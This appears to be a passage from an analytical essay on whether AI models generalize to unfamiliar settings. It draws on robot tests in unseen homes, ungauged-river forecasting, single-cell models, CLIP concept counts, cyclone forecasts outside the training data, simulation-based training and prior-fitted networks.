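### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Robots are a harder test because they have to act in the new environment, where a single mistake, such as dropping a towel, can spoil the attempt. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, maintains that generalization is a data problem. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs, and every 1,000 hours of the resulting dataset, Index, contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. To keep the variety high, Figure discards clips that closely resemble ones it already has.

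*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that robots can learn from video of human hands despite having different bodies, and that they gained most when their earlier training had covered diverse tasks, scenes and robot bodies. Physical Intelligence, the company behind that research and the robot model π0.7, plotted how the model in the study represented human and robot data. Without pretraining, the two kinds of data formed separate groups. As pretraining became more diverse, the groups overlapped, and robots did better on tests such as tidying a home they had never entered. The tests are needed as evidence because two sets of inputs can overlap even when inputs that need opposite answers are matched with each other.

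Figure ran a larger test of the idea in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced the test on 17 September 2026 and called "doing work in unseen places" the holy grail of robotics. The Helix 2.5 model controlled the robots, according to the company's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the write-up, explains that "zero-shot" applied to the homes, toys, towels and bedding, but not to the three chores. Figure had trained the model on each chore with data from other places.

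The robots had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed with two pillows and a quilt. Attempts received no partial credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety or a step took too long. Each chore had its own version of the model, which stayed fixed across all 30 homes.

Figure also trained a second set of models with the same design, settings and chore data, but starting from random weights instead of weights pretrained on Index. The successes were as follows.

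| Chore | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the first total as 9%, though the counts in its own chart come to 8.3%.

Since only the pretraining differed, it almost certainly caused the improvement, but the size of the improvement depends partly on the all-or-nothing scoring. If each of the four towels had the same independent chance of success, the overall rates of 62% with pretraining and 9% without it would mean about 89% and 54% per towel. For 14 toys, the corresponding figures are 94% and 81% per toy. A solid gain on each object thus becomes a sevenfold or eightfold gain on the chore.

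The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit was specific to Index. The previous model, Helix 02, started from a network already trained on images and text. A third set of models with that starting point would have shown whether videos of people doing chores are better than ordinary broad pretraining. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report, provides an indirect comparison. Helix 2.5, with half as much chore data, had the same success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site where Figure had collected data beforehand.

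According to the same report, none of the tested chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data. Figure's app takes in about 4.9 years of video a day, though, so 1.90% of one day's uploads would be about 800 hours. The model may well have been trained on many videos of people folding towels.

Two competitors weren't persuaded, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, argued that the results prove the opposite of what Figure intended. In his view, a system generalizes only if it works in the new place every time, so a method that copies human behaviour and fails 44% of the time does not generalize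 at all.

Ensslen's standard would also disqualify most systems in the environments they were trained in, where they sometimes fail too. Measuring the effect of a new environment would require comparing the 56% with the same models' success rate in the places that supplied their chore data. Zhao's objection is stronger because Zhao accepts that the skills transfer and questions whether anyone could use the result. A household with small children might reasonably decline a robot that leaves the job unfinished 44% of the time.

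Figure says more data will reduce the failures. It trained models on one, two, four and eight equal portions of Index, and the error in predicting the next movement fell with each doubling. A curve fitted to the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. But a steady fall in prediction error doesn't guarantee a steady rise in the share of chores finished, which is what the 56% measures.

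### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models offer a different kind of evidence, since their developers didn't build them mainly to operate robots. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a room with a new layout and lighting and changed details, such as a different melody to play.

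OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes when playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model tested could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

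This wasn't zero-shot in the sense of the Helix test, because the practice attempts gave the models a little experience of each task, though not of the scored scenes. Pretraining had given them the ability to read a scene, plan, write control code and correct it after a failure. Those abilities carried over well to tasks where the hard part is working out what to do, but hardly at all to stuffing soft clothes into a drum.

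This transfer is recent. In earlier experiments, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and that they couldn't control humanoids without a separately trained controller. By late November 2026, language models held the top two places in Playground's ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every model designed for robot control, according to the company's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

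Results on physical robots also support this view. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model spread out a crumpled T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

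This is encouraging for the clinic but hard to interpret. With Helix, Figure could check that the test objects were not in the chore data. But nobody outside the laboratories can check how much robotics text and video a general language model was trained on, so it is hard to tell how new the robot body was to the model.

### Rivers without gauges

Hydrologists also need predictions for places with little data. *Global River Forecasting with a Topology-Informed AI Foundation Model* (2026) reports that about 60% of the world's river basins lack long gauge records of daily water flow, yet people who live along those rivers still need flood warnings.

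*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, published in 2024 by Nearing and colleagues at Google, shows how varied training data can help within a single field. They trained one network on records from 5,680 gauges around the world. The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It predicted river flow from the weather and fixed facts about the land, such as slope and soil. To imitate rivers without gauges, they tested it on rivers whose records they had left out of training.

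The baseline was GloFAS, the global flood system of the European Copernicus programme, which simulates how water moves through the landscape. The network's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day, or better. Recombination is a plausible explanation. A steep valley with clay soil and monsoon rain may have no gauge, but there are gauges in other places that have each of these features. Water also follows the same physical laws in every valley, which makes rivers easier to model than patients.

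In 2026, Alexander Sun and Albert Sun went further and used models that had not been trained on river data. They tested several time-series foundation models, which learn to continue sequences of numbers from many fields, on more than 500 river basins in the United States. *An AI model trained on energy and transport data* (2026), a news article on the study, reports that one model, Sundial, performed nearly as well as an LSTM trained on decades of flow records from the same basins. Sundial did best on rivers fed by melting snow, which rise every spring and fall every summer, much as demand for electricity follows the seasons. Other foundation models did considerably worse.

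Rivers were harder to predict when they had several tributaries, dams, city runoff or a large supply of groundwater. A dam's operator decides when to release water, and data on traffic and electricity would not help predict that decision. According to a summary by IOP Publishing, the journal's publisher, the authors expect the models to improve as their training includes more earth science. That is a reasonable hope, but such training would also make rivers less of a new environment for the models.

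Google's network had trained on thousands of rivers but needed no past flows from the one it was predicting. Sundial had trained on no rivers, but it works by continuing a sequence, so it needs past flows that a river without a gauge doesn't have. *Global River Forecasting with a Topology-Informed AI Foundation Model* states more generally that methods relying on past flows fail in such basins. The Google result is therefore the relevant one for a village with no gauge. Sundial would be more useful where somebody installed a gauge last year and the record is still too short to train on.

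### Single cells

Zhao and Ting think transfer has been shown to work in language, but that robust transfer is still uncommon elsewhere, even in vision. Some of the results that fit the optimists' view least well come from biology.

Biologists can measure how active each of roughly 20,000 genes is in a single cell. Several groups have trained foundation models on tens of millions of such measurements, usually by hiding the activity of some genes and having the model predict it from the rest. If a model learns how genes regulate one another from this training, it should be able to predict what happens when a biologist switches a gene on or off, which would save many experiments.

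Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested this view in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They used data from cells in which biologists had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained five foundation models, including scGPT and Geneformer, and two other deep networks on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the effects of switching on the remaining pairs.

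The main baseline simply added the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If switching on gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and switching on gene B triples it, the baseline predicts that switching on both will multiply it by six. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline. In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of altering a gene that nobody had altered in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average effect of all the alterations in training.

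Kedzierska and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a task that doesn't involve predicting the results of experiments. They used scGPT and Geneformer, without further training, to group cells by type. Older methods generally did better, including one that just selects the genes whose activity varies most between cells.

These results weaken the case for broad pretraining because the conditions were favourable. The cells were human, the measurements were of a familiar kind, and in the first study the models even had training examples of the task, so an unfamiliar target can't explain the poor results.

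One reply is that the scoring was unfair. Miller and colleagues argued in a 2025 preprint that common error measures barely distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one. Suppose that altering a gene strongly affects 100 of 20,000 genes. A forecast of little change for every gene is then right about 99.5% of them, and a model that correctly identifies half of the 100 can improve the overall score only slightly. If it also adds a little noise to the other 19,900, it may score worse. Miller and colleagues found that deep models did beat uninformative baselines, such as the average, on measures that give more weight to the affected genes.

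This answers part of the criticism. A biologist usually wants to know which genes respond, so a measure dominated by genes that don't is a poor guide. But the additive rule is informative, since it uses the measured effects of both genes, and beating the average doesn't show that a model has learned how genes interact.

Another reply is that the models had the wrong pretraining. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' own results provide some evidence for this. Their linear model did only slightly better with information about genes learned from a large atlas of ordinary cells than with random numbers. When the information came from experiments that altered genes in another type of cell, the model did better than every other method they tried. In 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, similarly trained its State model on more than 100 million cells that researchers had altered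 with drugs, signalling molecules or genetic tools, and reported better predictions than simple baselines.

Pretraining can carry over to new cells if the data include the kind of variation that the new question is about. The 33 million cells used to pretrain scGPT came from many organs and donors, but they were ordinary cells, and undisturbed cells give little indication of what switching off a gene would do.

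## The view that transfer depends on similar data already seen

The cell models were trained on tens of millions of ordinary cells and then did badly at predicting altered ones. Sceptics of broad pretraining think both this failure and pretraining's successes occur because a model does well on a new task or in a new place only to the extent that its training data contained similar cases. They think a "zero-shot" success often means only that nobody has looked for those cases in the training data. CLIP recognised sketches because the web is full of them, but it misread handwritten digits because it had trained on hardly any.

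Researchers can test this view by checking whether a model is more accurate on things that occur often in its training data, and whether it gets worse at them after retraining without them.

### Counting concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, ran the first test on models that link images and text. They collected 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth", from 27 sets of test data, then counted how often each one occurred in the models' training data. To search the captions, they reduced every word to its dictionary form and looked up each concept in an index. Because captions often fail to describe the picture, they also ran an image-tagging model on the images and counted an example only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image tags. In one collection from Flickr, more than a third of the images shared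 no concept with their captions.

Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the count increased tenfold:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of training examples that contain the concept and b is the gain from ten times as many. The table gives the average accuracy of three of the CLIP models they tested.

| Examples of the concept in training | Trained on 12 million pairs | Trained on 400 million pairs, smaller model | Trained on 400 million pairs, larger model |
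|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 16.5% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 46.4% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 50.5% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 65.0% | 76.7% |

For the larger model, accuracy rises by 17.8 percentage points over three tenfold increases in the number of examples, or about 5.9 points per increase. At that rate, going from 5,000 examples to 50,000 brings the same gain as going from 5 to 50, but takes 45,000 more images instead of 45. If the trend continued, raising accuracy on the most common concepts in the table from 76.7% to 95% would take about 3.1 more tenfold increases, or roughly 1,200 times as many images. A concept with 5,000 examples would need about six million.

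These figures compare different concepts, though, rather than tracking one concept as its number of examples grows. The rare concepts in these tests include Cassin's finch and the Airbus A310, which are hard to tell from other finches and airliners no matter how many pictures one has seen. Some of the slope may therefore be due to the difficulty of the rare concepts rather than their scarcity.

The top row of the table, for concepts with no examples, fits two explanations. Across all the models, accuracy on these concepts ranged from 4% for one trained on 3 million pairs to 60% for the larger model in the table, which did slightly better on them than on concepts with one to ten examples. A sceptic can argue that the count is wrong. The researchers set their image tagger to avoid false matches, which made it miss real ones, and they left zero-count concepts out of their main analysis for this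 reason. They found no examples of the red-necked grebe, a water bird, among the 400 million pairs, though the web has many photographs of it. A believer in broad pretraining can argue that a model familiar with hundreds of other birds doesn't need an example, because the name describes the animal.

The relation is weaker in newer and larger models, but it remains. The last two columns show two models trained on the same data, and the larger one is 12.5 points more accurate on concepts with one to ten examples. The smaller model gains about 6.2 points for each tenfold increase in examples, so using the larger model raised accuracy about as much as having 100 times more examples would. Udandarao and colleagues also tested 40 CLIP models on 290 of the rarest concepts. The models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, but among the larger ones, each extra point on ImageNet was associated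 with almost 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

These findings concern models from 2024 and earlier, whose training data anyone could search. The companies that build the leading general models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't repeat the count. A rough substitute is to assume that what is rare in the public collections is also rare in the private ones. Frequencies in the four public collections compared correlate fairly well, at 0.63 to 0.97, but this is no evidence about data that a company bought or recorded for itself.

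### Removing images

Removing training data gives stronger evidence than counting it, because the test stays the same and only the training changes. Figure's comparison in the 30 homes did this, but it removed all the Index pretraining at once, so it couldn't show which part mattered.

In a follow-up to their count, Udandarao and colleagues started from 200 million image-text pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to the test images, and trained a CLIP model on the rest. Removing those pairs sharply lowered the model's accuracy. The model still did better on concepts with more remaining examples, so near-copies of the test images cannot account for the whole relation between how often a concept appears and how accurately the model recognizes it.

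A 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues gives less support to the view that transfer depends on similar data already seen. They suspected that CLIP beat ImageNet-trained models on sketches and unusual photographs only because the web contains close matches for those test images. They removed enough of these matches that CLIP's training data resembled the tests no more closely than ImageNet does. Accuracy dropped on some tests but stayed high overall.

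For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, several of the same researchers then trained some CLIP models only on photographs and others only on drawings, paintings and similar renditions. They found that much of CLIP's accuracy on each style depended on training on that style, and concluded that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalization.

The two results are compatible because removing the closest matches to a test sketch still leaves a huge number of other sketches to learn from, while removing the whole style leaves none. A model apparently needs cases of the same general kind as the one it will meet, but not a near-copy. It is therefore important in the clinic to know what counts as the same kind. Web images offer little help with this because the boundaries between kinds of pictures are unclear, whereas physics provides better boundaries between kinds of weather.

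### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Many AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model, so researchers know exactly which storms a model has trained on. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

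They worked with FourCastNet, which takes 20 measurements of the atmosphere all over the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces a forecast for several days. They prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

- the complete data;
- the data without any moment at which a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above existed anywhere, which removed a quarter of the total;
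- the data with a random quarter removed but every strong cyclone kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

The researchers trained five models on each of the five versions of the data, using different random starting weights, and tested all 25 models on 20 roughly Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre. The pressure in all 20 cyclones fell below 970 hectopascals, while tropical pressure in the second version of the data never went below 988.

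The models trained on the complete data forecast the 20 storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The models trained with a random quarter of the data removed did the same. The models trained without any strong cyclones failed, and the smaller amount of data can't be the reason, since removing a random quarter didn't cause the same failure. As a storm's real pressure approached 988, these models forecast much slower deepening, and their predicted pressure barely went below 980. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in training, they predicted that it would weaken.

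In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles an hour within a day, but every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to about Category 3. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, and the usual scores wouldn't have revealed one beforehand, because these models did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

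The models' training data still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those in the tropical cyclones, but these didn't help. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, while storms at higher latitudes draw theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air. Wind and pressure are therefore related differently in the two kinds of storm.

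Training on strong cyclones from one ocean helped models predict them in another. Models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still predicted that every storm tested there would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as models trained on the complete data. Models trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also did much better in the North Atlantic than models trained without strong cyclones from anywhere. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal the location, so a model could have learned that severe cyclones happen only in certain places.

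In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a second case with newer models. A storm in April 2024 dropped about 60 millimetres of rain on the Dubai area within 12 hours, when the most in the training data for that area was 33. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers trained GraphCast a little further on altered data, in which no such storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30, though it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

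The Dubai study distinguishes "translocation", which means learning about strong events from strong events in other places, from "extrapolation", which means learning about them from weaker events in the same place. It found evidence only of translocation. Its experiment is less clean than the cyclone study, however, because it changed the rainfall figures instead of deleting the storms. GraphCast in effect learned that storms of this type never bring more than 30 millimetres, and applied this false rule to Dubai. The drop in forecast rainfall shows that data from elsewhere affect the local forecast, but not what GraphCast would have predicted if the heavy storms had been missing from its training data.

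Similar events in the training data were also not always enough for an accurate forecast. GraphCast had trained on a storm of this type that brought 126 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, yet it predicted only about 60 millimetres for a Florida storm that brought 90. The researchers attribute part of this shortfall to neural networks' tendency to smooth out small, intense features.

Since then, AI forecasts of cyclones have improved a great deal. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with physics-based forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF on cyclones from 2025. FGN, the best AI model, forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. Its peak winds were still too weak, and the physics-based forecasts were closer. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that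 WeatherNext Cyclones, which also trained on a worldwide database of past cyclones, beats the leading operational models on intensity as well, by a day or more of advance warning.

Sceptics can accept all of this, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that also occur on many ordinary days, and WeatherNext Cyclones had a large collection of cyclones to learn from. The relevant test of their view is an event stronger than any in the data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports that AI models do worse on such events. One proposed remedy is to add invented extremes to the data, such as the hurricanes in *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026), which were made by altering real ones.

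If what holds for storms also holds for patients, the pneumonia model could do well at the clinic without training on any X-rays from the village, as long as its training data included equally severe lung scars from somewhere else. If the data included only milder scars, training on them might help little.

### The air fryer

This is harder to judge for robots, because their training data come from so many sources. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's April announcement of a robot model, describes an attempt to find out where a new ability had come from. The company trained the model on data from many kinds of robot, videos of people, and images and text from the web. It had collected no demonstrations of cooking with an air fryer, but it told a robot to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". After a few false starts, the robot did only part of the task.

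The robot did much better when a person talked it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The company then used these instructions to train a second model that gives them automatically. With this model, the robot could load the air fryer about as well as it had with a person coaching it, and nobody had needed to demonstrate the movements.

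The staff wanted to find out how the model had learned about air fryers. "After a lot of searching", they found two related recordings from a home, in which a robot pushed the basket into an air fryer and put the basket at one end of the counter. They also found some data from DROID, a public collection recorded with a different robot arm. None of it looked much like what their robot was now doing. They think the model probably learned the rest from the web.

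Their other example was folding laundry. The company had recorded people folding clothes by remote control with a small two-armed robot, but never with the UR5e, a much larger and heavier pair of industrial arms. *π0.7*, the accompanying technical paper by Ai, Amin and colleagues, compared the model on the UR5e with ten experienced operators who had never folded a shirt with that robot either. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and the model in 80%. In the recordings, people had tilted the small robot's grippers to press the fabric against the table, but the model lowered the UR5e's grippers straight down, which suits the longer arms better.

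A sceptic will point out that the training data covered every part of the new tasks. The model had seen air fryers, had learned to pick up vegetables, had folded shirts with one robot and had done other jobs with the UR5e. It also did better on familiar tasks, where success rates were often above 90%, than on unfamiliar ones, where they were between 60% and 80%. Supporters of broad pretraining can accept all this and still consider the result a success, because two recordings of someone moving a basket don't show how to cook sweet potatoes. In their view, generalization means combining what was already learned to do a new job. Ai and colleagues take this position. They concede that they often can't tell which tasks are unseen, and that the model may mostly be "remixing" behaviours from other situations, but they argue that this makes little practical difference to someone who wants the job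 done.

They also trained one model without the 20% of the robot data that contained the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did substantially worse on short tasks that neither had practised. In *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, a review of the field, Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) also describe a trend for more diverse training data to improve generalization. Both sides can claim this evidence too, because more variety gives a model more pieces to combine but also makes it more likely that the training data already contains something close to the test.

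The dispute is therefore hard to settle by searching the training data. Finding a similar recording shows that the data had some coverage of the task, but failing to find one may only mean that it had an unexpected label. If the company that assembled the data needed a long search to find two recordings, an outsider studying a general language model has little hope of showing that a task is new to the model.

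### Answers that nobody had

Mathematical questions that have been open for decades avoid this problem, because nobody knew the answers and so they cannot be in the training data. AI answered several such questions in 2026. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on most random inputs. According to the news site The Quantum Insider, the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Later in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for another old problem, finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

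This refutes the crudest sceptical view, that a model can only look up or slightly adapt answers it has seen. A more careful sceptic would say that the data contained the definitions, the techniques and thousands of related proofs, and that the models combined them. That may well be true, as it is of most human mathematics, but a sceptic who says this accepts that models can combine familiar pieces into results that no person had reached.

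More important for the clinic, a proof can be checked without labelled examples. Lean, a program that verifies each step of an argument, has certified the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. If it makes 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and a checker can identify the ones that do. Without a checker, someone would have to pick out about five correct proofs from some 4,995 wrong ones. Diagnosis is like the case without a checker, because nothing in an X-ray certifies that "pneumonia" is the right answer.

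The rules of logic are also the same in every problem, so a new problem shifts the distribution of questions without changing how a question relates to its correct answer. By contrast, a model could not work out by reasoning alone which brand of test strip the clinic had bought. The proofs are therefore good evidence that models can produce new answers, but much weaker evidence that they will be right in a new setting.

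Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test based on physics, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Nobody would need to search the training data for the answer, since no text from before 1911 contains it. Judges could also check a candidate theory against observations, because astronomers knew by then that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's laws do not explain.

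The test would be difficult to run fairly. Scans of old books often include modern prefaces and notes, and a few stray sentences about curved spacetime would spoil the test. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. A success would be easier to interpret, though sceptics could still say that the necessary ideas were already in the training data, since special relativity dates from 1905 and the mathematics of curved spaces from the 1850s. That argument would make their position hard to distinguish from the one they set out to criticise.

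### An experiment to separate the two views

Researchers still disagree about whether the training data must include the combination itself or only each piece of it. Someone with a large, fully searchable archive of chest X-rays could test this by training three models. They would train the first on everything except images that both show old lung scars and come from a portable machine, keeping all the images with only one of these features. They would train the second without any images of old scars, and the third without an equal number of randomly chosen images. They would then test all three on labelled X-rays that have both features. If the pieces are enough, the first model should do about as well as the third, and only the second should fail. If the combination is needed, the first should do clearly worse than the third.

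The cyclone study came close to this design. The models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still had strong cyclones from elsewhere and ordinary Western Pacific weather in their training data. They kept much of their skill on strong Western Pacific cyclones but lost some, which may partly support each side. But removing those cyclones also cut the number of strong cyclones in training by about half, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the loss.

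One more training set would separate the two explanations. It would omit the same number of strong cyclones, but from across all oceans, so that some from the Western Pacific remained. If models trained on it forecast Western Pacific storms clearly better than the models trained without any strong ones from there, then having examples of strong storms in that ocean mattered. If they did no better, the models could combine what they had learned from other examples without them. Training one FourCastNet model takes about a week on four graphics processors, so training five would take about 140 processor-days.

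## The view that simulators, physics and written knowledge can replace data

People often know a lot about a place that has supplied no data. In the clinic's case, a nurse could settle the question of the two brands of test strip by reading the leaflet in the box, although every method that learns from unlabelled photographs fails on it. A census gives the villagers' ages, and retired doctors remember which lung diseases were common there thirty years ago.

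Some of this knowledge applies to conditions that nobody has recorded. The equations for air, heat and water, for example, also hold for storms stronger than any on record. This is probably one reason why physics-based forecasts still beat AI models on record-breaking weather. If people can turn what they know into training material, they can train a model for a place where nobody has collected data.

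### Practising in simulated worlds

Engineers understand the mechanics of a robot's body well, but they can't know every floor it will walk on. If they train a controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, in a simulator with one fixed floor, it may learn movements that work only at that exact friction. Domain randomization avoids this by varying the properties the engineers are unsure of, such as friction, the mass of each limb, and the delay between a command and the movement. The engineers choose a range for each property, and each simulated robot gets a random value from each range. Training adjusts the controller to raise its average score across all these simulations. The engineers then copy it unchanged to a real robot. If the real floor and body fall within the ranges, they should be no harder to handle than the simulated ones.

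The method also works for camera images. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects, using only simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions for training. The images looked nothing like photographs, but the network could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

In 2026, Figure used domain randomization for the balance controller of Helix 02, the predecessor of the model it tested in 30 homes. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained this controller entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. The controller is a small network with 10 million parameters that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Two other networks set the robot's actions and target postures, and the controller keeps the robot upright as it carries them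 out. In Figure's demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen, completing 61 actions in four minutes without help.

Figure did use more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, converted to the robot's joints. The recordings provided movements to imitate, and the simulator computed what happened when a robot's body tried them. Simulation therefore avoided thousands of falls by real robots, but Figure still needed examples. One successful demonstration also isn't enough to establish a failure rate, and the announcement doesn't list which properties Figure varied or how widely.

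If the range is too narrow, the controller can fail on floors outside it. A foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds the friction coefficient times the weight it carries. Suppose the engineers vary the coefficient between 0.4 and 1. The controller can then learn steps that push sideways with 35% of the robot's weight, since these never cause a slip in simulation. On a wet tile floor with a coefficient of 0.2, every such step slips. Training didn't reward gentler steps, and the controller has never practised recovering on a floor this slippery.

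A controller that does well on average in simulation can still fail on the real robot, even if the robot's properties lie within the simulated ranges. Suppose the robot's friction, mass and delay each fall within a particular tenth of their range. If the program draws the three values independently and evenly, only about one simulated world in 1,000 matches the robot on all three, or 200 in 200,000. A controller that fails in 1% of the worlds fails in 2,000, which could include all 200 that match. That is unlikely, since controllers usually behave similarly in similar worlds, but widening the ranges makes matching worlds even rarer.

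Wider ranges also force a compromise. A controller that must stay upright on ice will shuffle on every floor, unless it can estimate how slippery the floor is from its last few steps. In 2019 OpenAI used a network with a memory to adapt in this way, in a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. The training program widened each range whenever the network performed well in the current one. The hand kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or prodded it with a toy giraffe, neither of which they had simulated. But it solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time.

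Developers can also narrow the ranges by measuring the place. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software that turns a real robot and its surroundings into a simulation, then makes many variations of it for training and testing. This gives up part of the original aim, because somebody has to visit the place first, and developers still have to judge what to copy. Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that building a simulation that captures the properties on which success depends takes a lot of labour.

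For the clinic, developers could take the hospitals' labelled X-rays and randomly vary the blur, contrast and angle to imitate portable machines. Old lung scars would be harder to imitate, because the developers would need to know what the scars look like to add them to an image, and no equations describe scar tissue as well as existing ones describe a falling robot.

### Inventing whole data sets

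Sometimes people can't describe a setting well enough to simulate it, but they do know what data sets are generally like. Usually only a few measurements matter, most measurements are noisy, and causes act through other causes. Statisticians call such a set of expectations a prior. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-fitted networks, which are trained using only a prior.

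1. Draw a random rule for generating data, t, from the prior.
2. Use the rule to generate a small data set, with inputs and correct answers.
3. Give the network most of the cases with their answers, D, and one further input, x, without its answer, y.
4. Adjust the network to reduce −log q(y | x, D), where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer.
5. Start again with a new rule, millions of times.

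The finished network receives a real data set in the same form and fills in the missing answers without any further training.

The test strips illustrate why this works. Suppose half of all invented clinics use strips that turn blue for infected patients, the other half use strips that turn blue for uninfected patients, and both kinds are right 90% of the time. Half of the patients are infected. The network receives one labelled case, a blue strip from an infected patient, and must estimate the chance that a second patient with a blue strip is infected. The first case makes it 90% likely that blue means infected at this clinic, so the chance that the second patient is infected is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This situation occurs many times during training, and the second patient is infected in 82% of those cases. The average penalty is lowest if the network answers 82%, so training pushes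 it towards that figure, though nobody programmed the calculation.

In general, the best possible answer is

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, t) × p(t | D)

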